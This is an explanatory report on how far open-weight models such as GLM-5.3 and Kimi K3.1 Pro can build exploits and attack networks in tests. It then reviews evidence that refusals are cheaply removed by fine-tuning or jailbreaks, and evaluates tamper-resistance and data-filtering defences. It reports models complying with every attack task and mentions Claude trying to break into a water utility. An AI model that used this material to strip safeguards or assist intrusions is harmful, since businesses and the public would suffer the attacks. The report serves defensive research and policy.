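GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, brought open-weight models much closer to the leading hosted models at building exploits. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

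Anthropic's tests suggested a smaller difference. The company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described a model that could build complete exploits by itself and whose safeguards were easy to bypass. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be chance.

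A second Anthropic test used 100 tasks based on open-source programs. GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program's execution in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero. These rates are low, but an attacker can run a model repeatedly and needs only one exploit that works.

Anthropic also let a researcher use GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day. The model produced a working attack from previously unknown flaws, with less than an hour of supervision from the researcher. This is one demonstration by an expert, so it does not show how often the model would succeed or how well a beginner would do with it.

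Each company had a commercial reason to prefer its own result. Z.ai was about to publish a model that critics might consider too dangerous, while Anthropic sells access to models it keeps under its own control. But the figures do not necessarily conflict, because the companies compared GLM-5.3 with different versions of Mythos, and Z.ai's percentage probably includes credit for unfinished exploits, which Anthropic did not count.

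The ExploitBench results from July and September are also hard to compare. The strongest hosted models completed about half of the exploits in the joint government test, but Mythos Preview completed only 14% in Anthropic's. The testers must have used different models, computing budgets or definitions of success. The rise from Kimi K3's zero to GLM-5.3's 50 therefore doesn't measure how much open-weight models improved over the two months.

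Independent testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Whole attacks remained harder for GLM-5.3 than single exploits. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. It moved between machines, repaired its own tools when they failed and refused no tasks. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

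### Six versions of Firefox

In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser that hundreds of millions of people use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of those versions. The fastest attack took 12 hours to build.

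Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing once the preparation was done. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but could spread the cost over many victims.

The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on the attempt. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a more capable open-weight model or better instructions might succeed. They told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

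A saboteur can use stolen files and passwords to get in. Cyber ranges skip this step, so the Firefox study suggests that an open-weight model could help with more of an attack than the range results cover. But nobody in the study used the stolen information to enter a company's network, and Ament and colleagues do not say whether such models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

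Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The company had removed some security data from the model's training data, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. AISI says it was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

One of these ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that is better protected than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the network's designers followed baseline security guidance, running antivirus software on every machine and disabling weaker login methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did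 not finish.

These results show that a downloadable model can sometimes defeat the kind of basic protection that many businesses rely on, but there were too few attempts to tell which model is better. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It did not have to alter Kimi or trick it into helping, because Kimi refused nothing.

Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, an attacker with a success rate of 3 in 10 would spend about $140 per success, much less than a day's pay for a skilled person. Open-weight models can be even cheaper. In July, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

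Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing and securing it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in.

Two newer hosted models from OpenAI did complete it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took no more than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168. Its safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

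These results are the best available guide to what open-weight models may do next. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so with a gap of four to seven months, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's hosted capabilities in 2027, according to Martin. These forecasts could be wrong if hosted models have just made another unusually large jump, or if developers withhold their strongest open-weight models.

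### Has an open-weight model attacked industrial equipment?

The test result closest to physical sabotage comes from a hosted model. AISI has a second older range, Cooling Tower, which Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* describes as a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that no model had completed it before.

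No open-weight model is known to have completed Cooling Tower. In June, Epoch AI noted that AISI had reported zero successes in ten attempts for every other model. At the time, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as hosted models that had failed Cooling Tower. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more likely to succeed, because it matches Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks in general. But AISI made that comparison on simulated corporate networks, and skill at taking over office computers may not carry over to industrial equipment.

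A model that completed a simulation might also fail to damage a real factory or cause a blackout. Real plants differ from one another, and operators can notice that a machine is behaving oddly and stop it by hand. At Monterrey's water utility, a password was enough to stop Claude. But production can stop without anyone gaining access to the equipment, as it did at JLR.

### What follows for an ordinary business

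A small company with few defences should assume that an attacker no longer needs much skill to get from one stolen password to control of its network. Many such companies have probably escaped serious attacks because they were not worth a skilled intruder's time. If an attempt costs tens of dollars and needs little supervision, attackers can afford to target these companies too.

Basic protections are still worth having. Even on Doing Life, which had only baseline security, Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in 7 of 10 attempts. But a company that has installed antivirus software and disabled weak logins still needs the offline backups and separated networks described earlier.

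Monitoring is probably the most valuable addition, because none of the models had to avoid being caught. An attack that takes about 15 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, could start after the staff go home and finish by the next morning. A company that checks its security alerts only during office hours might discover the attack too late to stop it.

Businesses also still need to install updates promptly, but the Firefox study shows the limits of doing so, because the model attacked each version of the browser while that version was current. A business cannot fix a flaw before the software's maker supplies the correction, but it can keep one compromised browser from giving an intruder access to everything else, for instance by having administrators use separate accounts for administration and browsing.

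These results do not mean that a downloaded model can break into any company its user chooses. Martin quotes AISI's caution about Doing Life and its harder version: "Neither range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network." The test scores also don't measure how likely a business is to be attacked, which depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get an initial foothold, and whether a model helps them more than the tools and stolen passwords they already have.

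## Can a released model's safeguards be made hard to remove?

Nobody has found a way to make a released model keep refusing harmful requests once a determined person has its weights. Researchers have slowed some kinds of tampering, but the best-known defence also made its model much worse at ordinary work, and no defence has withstood the full range of attacks in independent tests. The attack skills described in the last section are therefore available to anyone who can remove a model's refusals or find a copy with them already removed. Neither step was needed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's tests.

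### How cheaply refusals come off

In 2023, several research groups showed that people with a model's weights could undo its trained refusals with very little further training. The safeguards broke down after "only a handful of fine-tuning steps", according to the summary in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025). A step is one small adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples. Further studies in 2024 confirmed the finding.

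A released model's safeguards are easy to remove because refusal training mostly affects whether the model answers and leaves its skills in place. Someone who wants an exploit from a capable model only has to stop it from refusing, which is a much smaller change than teaching it how exploits work.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents may therefore get an assistant that helps with requests the original would have refused. The company should test refusals again after fine-tuning, because the developer's published results are for the original model.

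### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as shipped

An attacker may not need to modify a model's weights if its safeguards are already weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded 64% to 100% of the time. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who failed once could expect to succeed within a few tries. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison.

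Z.ai described GLM-5.3's protections as substantial. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

CAISI described the results of the US government's tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, as "mixed". The testers first gave the model 30 requests about such things as planning attacks, sabotage and evading defences, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and still refused most when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. When a jailbreak had an effect, it often made the answer less detailed.

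The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit in up to 300 turns, and it never refused. This result is more important for sabotage, because a safeguard that reacts mainly to stated bad intentions will miss an intruder who doesn't mention them.

These results probably understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because CAISI tested it with its trained refusals intact and notes that people who host the model themselves can remove them. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights but tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on, so some of the American models' advantage would disappear if their weights became public.

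GLM-5.2 had been out for little more than a week when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported a security consultant's account of hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy its safeguards were to bypass. Forum talk is weak evidence of actual attacks, but it suggests that word of poor safeguards spreads quickly.

### Training against simulated tampering

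The best-known attempt to build a lasting safeguard is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues first described in 2024 and published in final form in 2025. They assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but has a limited budget. An attacker who can spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards instead, so no safeguard can be expected to stop them.

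A defence also has to leave the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with random noise would make a model highly resistant to tampering, but also useless.

In TAR, the developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. The developer then runs many rounds of simulated attack. In each round, the developer fine-tunes the current model as an attacker might, measures how much of the harmful behaviour has come back, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would restore less of it. The developer also tests the model on ordinary material in every round and corrects any loss of skill.

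In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that give the smallest value of this expression:

**λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)**

The first half of the formula concerns safety. Attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and L_TR is a penalty that is high when the attacked model behaves harmfully on a set of test examples, D_TR. E averages this penalty over many different attacks. The second half concerns usefulness. L_retain is a penalty for doing worse on ordinary material, D_retain, or for processing it differently from the model produced by the first phase. The developer chooses the two λs, which set how much each half counts.

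Unlike ordinary safety training, TAR applies its safety penalty to the model after the attack, so a safeguard that works only until someone tampers with it does not reduce the penalty.

The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go as badly as possible, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack before the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about what to write next. With enough training, this hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

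### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, using 26 different fine-tuning attacks. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, where guessing would score about 25%. The questions cover expert background knowledge that somebody planning harm would need, without directly covering dangerous details. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Low scores are better in the first three columns of figures, and high scores are better in the last two.

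| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | Best other defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR resisted the attacks far better than the other defences. Afterwards, the model with TAR scored only a few points above guessing on computer security, while models with the other defences had recovered most of what they had lost. But TAR also lowered general-knowledge scores, by 7.5 points in the computer-security version and by more than 11 in the other two. A developer competing to publish the best open-weight model would find that loss hard to accept.

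The scores after tampering are averages over all 26 attacks, which makes any defence look stronger than it is. A real attacker can try several methods and keep the altered model that works best, so the most successful attack matters more than the average one.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to sabotage. A model that does badly on a security quiz could still run commands through a stolen administrator account, as the agent in the JADEPUFFER attack did. Much of what such an agent needs is general skill at programming and managing servers, which TAR is designed to preserve. Suppressing that skill would make these models much less useful to the businesses that download them.

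The claims for TAR also became weaker between versions of the paper. The 2024 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published version says hundreds of steps, and gives 500 as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. The earlier version called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", but the published one says only that progress is possible.

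Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review which observed that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred. Developers test a defence against the attacks they have thought of, so their figures are best treated as an upper limit until someone else has tried to break it.

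### Models that destroy themselves

A more drastic idea is to build a model that loses its general ability when someone retrains it for harm. The attacker would remove the refusals but be left with a model too weak to be useful. Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced the term "self-destructing models" in 2023. Tamirisa and colleagues found that an attacker could overcome Henderson's earlier approach by retraining for longer.

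Self-degraded defence (SDD), a newer defence of this kind, did little better in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues applied it to two post-trained models. After malicious tampering, each model's average harmfulness was within 0.04 of its undefended version's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even if a self-destructing model worked, an attacker who ruined one copy could start again from the original download with a different method, losing only the computing time spent on the first attempt. The mechanism would also have to distinguish harmful retraining from legitimate retraining. That is hard in computer security, where a company teaching a model to find flaws in its own products might use much the same examples as an intruder. If the mechanism went off by mistake, the company would lose the ability it was trying to improve.

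### How researchers measure durability

Papers on these defences have used different attacks and tests, so their results are hard to compare. Two projects from 2026 tried to make them comparable.

TamperBench, the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI study mentioned earlier, defeated the safeguards of all 21 models it tested. Five of them were versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR. The study tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two imitated honest users who weaken a model by accident, and the other seven were malicious.

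For every combination of model and attack, the researchers tried up to 40 variations and kept the one that weakened the safeguards most. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. A variation counted only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth.

The last condition, that the model stay capable, keeps the test realistic. Without it, a search for the most harmful-looking model can end with one that agrees to every request but performs too poorly to be of much use to someone planning to sabotage a company. In one such case, a model's general score dropped from 59% to 18%.

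TamperTest looks at what happens during an attack as well as at the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned each model for 500 steps and tested it every 100. At each check, they multiplied the model's safety by its capability. Safety was the share of questions on dangerous biology that the model got wrong, and capability was its average accuracy on three general tests. They then added up the results over the whole attack to get a single score, the tamper resistance integral:

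**TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from step 0 to the last step**

In an invented example, models A and B both start with a safety score of 0.8 and end with 0.3, while their capability score stays at 0.6. A's safeguard holds until the last check, but B's fails within the first 100 steps. Model C keeps a safety score of 0.9 throughout, but its defence has reduced its capability score to 0.15.

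| Steps of fine-tuning | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.135 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| 300 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| 500 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| Sum | 2.58 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Average (sum ÷ 6) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.135 |

Testing only before and after the attack would give A and B the same rating, although B's attacker had to do far less work. C ranks last despite being the safest, because the product of the two numbers is low when either is low. The published scores are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed presumably averaged over the attack, as in the last row.

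The safety score counts any wrong answer about biology as safe, whatever the reason for it. A small model that never learned much biology can therefore score well without any safeguard, and guessing on four-option questions gives a safety score of 0.75. The score is most useful for comparing the same model with and without a defence.

### What the 2026 evaluations found

In TamperBench, the most effective attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74, regardless of the model's family, size or added defences. Models of 7 to 8 billion weights without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. They kept at least nine-tenths of their general score, so in these tests the attacks made them compliant with little loss of general ability.

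TAR did best of the five defended versions in the worst case, but it only reduced the top harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76, which would still leave an attacker with a largely compliant model. It also lowered the model's general performance much more than Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. On TamperBench's general test, the TAR version scored about 18% before anyone had tampered with it, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

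Dahlgren and Muhamed reached a similar conclusion from their eleven models. The TAR version of Llama 3 came last, with a score of 0.145 in their results table and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. It therefore got about 8% of the biology questions and 14% of the general ones right, both worse than guessing on a four-option test. The model probably often failed to give usable answers, which is consistent with the formatting problems in TamperBench.

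It is hard to say exactly why these results are so much worse than the original ones. The tests were different, and developers can release several versions of a defended model with different trade-offs. But two independent groups found the same severe loss of ability, so a developer should not rely on the original paper's 7.5 points as an estimate of how much ability a model would lose with TAR.

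Another defended Llama model, trained with latent adversarial training, did better in TamperTest, scoring 0.321 against 0.316 for an undefended model. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe this as the best balance among the defended versions, but its lead over the undefended model is too small to mean much when each test had only 100 questions. The undefended model was also a slightly newer release of Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. A small Microsoft model with no added tamper defence had the highest score, 0.358.

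Hossain and colleagues also built their own defended models, in case the published versions were poor examples. They applied seven defences to each of three base models, using the settings the defences' inventors recommended. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly what guessing would give, and attackers could still make those models comply. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

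Most of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer, while the open-weight models that worry security agencies are much larger. Greater size does not appear to protect a model against tampering. In a smaller set of tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after tampering, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version under the same kind of attack. A larger model costs more to fine-tune, but a successful attacker also gets a more capable tool.

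A model that resists fine-tuning may not resist other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found this with three open-weight models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard.

TamperBench scored written answers to many kinds of harmful requests, and TamperTest used biology questions. These evaluations are good evidence that refusals can be removed and that ordinary abilities remain, but none of them measured whether an altered model could break into a company. The cyber-range results in the last section are a better guide to what an attacker could do with a capable model once its refusals are removed.

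### A moving target

The pessimistic view is that developers cannot keep up with attackers. A developer has to choose a defence before release and cannot change the published weights afterwards, while attackers can wait for better methods and try as often as they like. Tamirisa and colleagues saw a little of this while developing TAR, when they kept adding new attacks to their tests because those attacks had broken earlier versions. They could repair TAR each time, but a developer cannot repair a model that is already on thousands of computers.

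Attackers gain other advantages over time. Computing becomes cheaper, so removing the same safeguard will cost less next year than it does this year. Removal also takes less skill, because AI agents can do more of the engineering work that fine-tuning involves. And since an attacker can always train a model from scratch instead, the most protection any safeguard can give falls as training becomes cheaper.

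A defence may be worth having even if it can be broken, because many would-be saboteurs have little money or expertise, and some would give up if removing a model's refusals took serious work. TamperBench offers some support for this. When Hossain and colleagues used a much weaker attack and tuned the defences to resist it, one defence lowered a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The benefit was smaller on other models, and every defended model scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

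Defences can also reduce accidental damage to safeguards. One of the defended Llama models in TamperBench had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version. This could mean that fewer business assistants lose their refusals without anyone noticing, though it would not stop a saboteur.

Attackers don't each have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, which is a problem for the optimistic reply. One skilled person can remove the model's refusals and publish the result for everyone else to download, a trade that a later section examines. Members of The Gentlemen ransomware gang were already sharing an "uncensored" version of Qwen in April 2026. A defence that would stop 99 out of 100 attackers working alone may therefore protect very few companies if the hundredth shares the altered model.

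Making safeguards harder to remove would help more if it delayed the first successful removal. Suppose the most capable modifiers needed three months to strip a new model's safeguards instead of a few days. Software makers could use the model during those months to find and fix flaws before criminals had a copy without safeguards. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best hosted ones, so a three-month delay would be a substantial gain. But neither TamperBench nor TamperTest suggests that current defences would provide it, since attackers in both needed at most a modest amount of fine-tuning.

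For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should assume that someone will remove its refusals soon after release, and judge how dangerous the model would be without them. Refusals are still worth including because they deter casual misuse and take little effort to add. To protect against serious attackers, some researchers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

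## Can a model be built without the dangerous skills?

Developers can build a model that never learns certain dangerous facts, and this safeguard has withstood far more tampering than trained refusals have. But the successes so far are in biology and medicine. When Moonshot AI removed security material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the released model still built working exploits for about four in five of the flaws in the company's own test.

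The main weakness of refusal training is that it leaves a model's skills in place, and data filtering is meant to avoid this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a "wrapper" on top of what a model can already do. If the model never learned a skill, removing the wrapper would not expose it. An attacker would have to teach the model that skill, which takes suitable training material and much more computing than stopping a model from refusing.

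### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In the study, researchers from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford wanted to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured what the model knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless expert knowledge.

The filtering had two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched all the training documents for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checking. But a word such as "pathogen" also appears in plenty of harmless writing, so a small model trained on labelled examples then checked the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that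 went into training, so a developer who can train a model also has the computing power to filter its data.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that contained enough of the listed terms, without applying the second check. This strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used the same rule in the main phase but added the second check in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

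Unlike TAR, filtering caused no visible loss of general ability on tests of reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning and 53 subjects outside biology. But the Deep Ignorance team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and acknowledges that its models are not competitive with other open-weight models of similar size. Filtering might cause a stronger model to lose abilities that these tests did not pick up.

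The researchers also had to guard against lucky guesses, because always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on WMDP-Bio. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test, in which the filtered models judged each answer without seeing the others and did no better than chance.

### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted the attacks throughout and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which almost anyone could rent.

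One of the methods the team compared was circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles how a model processes text on a chosen subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. But its protection quickly wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge. A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents would therefore be less likely to accidentally undo filtering than circuit breaking.

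O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a large amount, because someone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect. That obstacle is probably lower for hacking, because working exploits for many known flaws are already public.

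### What the filter could not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. The team prepared 1,000 new questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the abstract of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the team supplied the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such text by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues note that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without a model. This is less reassuring for sabotage, because a saboteur also wants the model to do the work. At Monterrey's water utility, Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and then tried to break in. Filtering information about an industrial product out of a model's training data would not stop the model from reading the manual later.

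Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied text, so the two defences work well together. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. The team also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models' ignorance last longer. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores.

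The most important limitation for businesses is that the study tested biological knowledge, not cyberattack skills. Its models answered single questions and were not trained to follow instructions or run commands on a network. The results therefore do not show that filtering would keep a model from building exploits.

### Medicine and proteins

Later studies, also outside computer security, made filtering more precise and more durable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability just as much and did less damage to harmless abilities. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing. That figure describes how little the models learned during training, not how much computing it would take to teach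 them medicine afterwards.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford's models had at most 1.8 billion weights. Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many.

A developer can also train a model to be worse at a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and, at intervals during training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the model needed to match an unfiltered one. At a billion weights, it needed more than 20 times as many tokens as a model trained with filtering alone. An attacker with enough medical papers could still bring the model up to that level.

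Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, which learns from genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. This material is easier to find than dangerous program code, because scientific databases record which organism a sequence came from, while code has no equivalent label for what an attacker could do with it.

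### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased.

Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. In mid-training, developers train a model on selected, high-quality text after it has processed most of its training text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. For the open-weight release, the company removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

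Park (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, without new pretraining. K3.1 Pro therefore started with whatever K3's base model had learned about security during pretraining.

Moonshot measured the effect by testing whether models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The model received the program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its normal protections on. To solve a task, the model had to exploit the flaw to run any code it chose, within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for its own models and for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

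| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who can try several flaws, or try the same one more than three times, would hardly notice the difference.

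Even that small effect may be partly luck. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, removing the data lowered the model's score by just two tasks, which could easily be chance. The rise from K3's 7 to the released model's 17 is much too large to dismiss as chance. AISI's cyber ranges also showed that the released model was still a capable attacker.

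Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because hosted models that had been public for at least three months were still ahead of it. But providers keep control of their hosted models, so a weaker downloadable model can still give saboteurs something they did not have before.

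### Why biology and hacking came out differently

The two experiments differed in much more than their subject.

| | Deep Ignorance | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Facts about biology | Building exploits |
| Size of model | 6.9 billion weights | About 2.8 trillion weights |
| Where developers filtered | Main and final training phases | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| What the model had to do | Answer questions from memory | Attack a program whose code it could read |
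| Result of filtering | No better than chance on the harder test | 81.0% instead of 90.5% |

The most common explanation is that attack skill grows out of general programming ability. To build an exploit, a model has to read code, work out how it handles unexpected input, write more code and correct it when it fails. A model practises all of this when it learns to program, even if it never sees an attack. Much dangerous biology, by contrast, consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, which a filter can recognise by their vocabulary.

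O'Brien and colleagues suspected something similar when they looked at earlier attempts to filter out toxic writing. Some of those models became easier to trick into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They did not test practical skills, and hacking depends on both facts and general ability.

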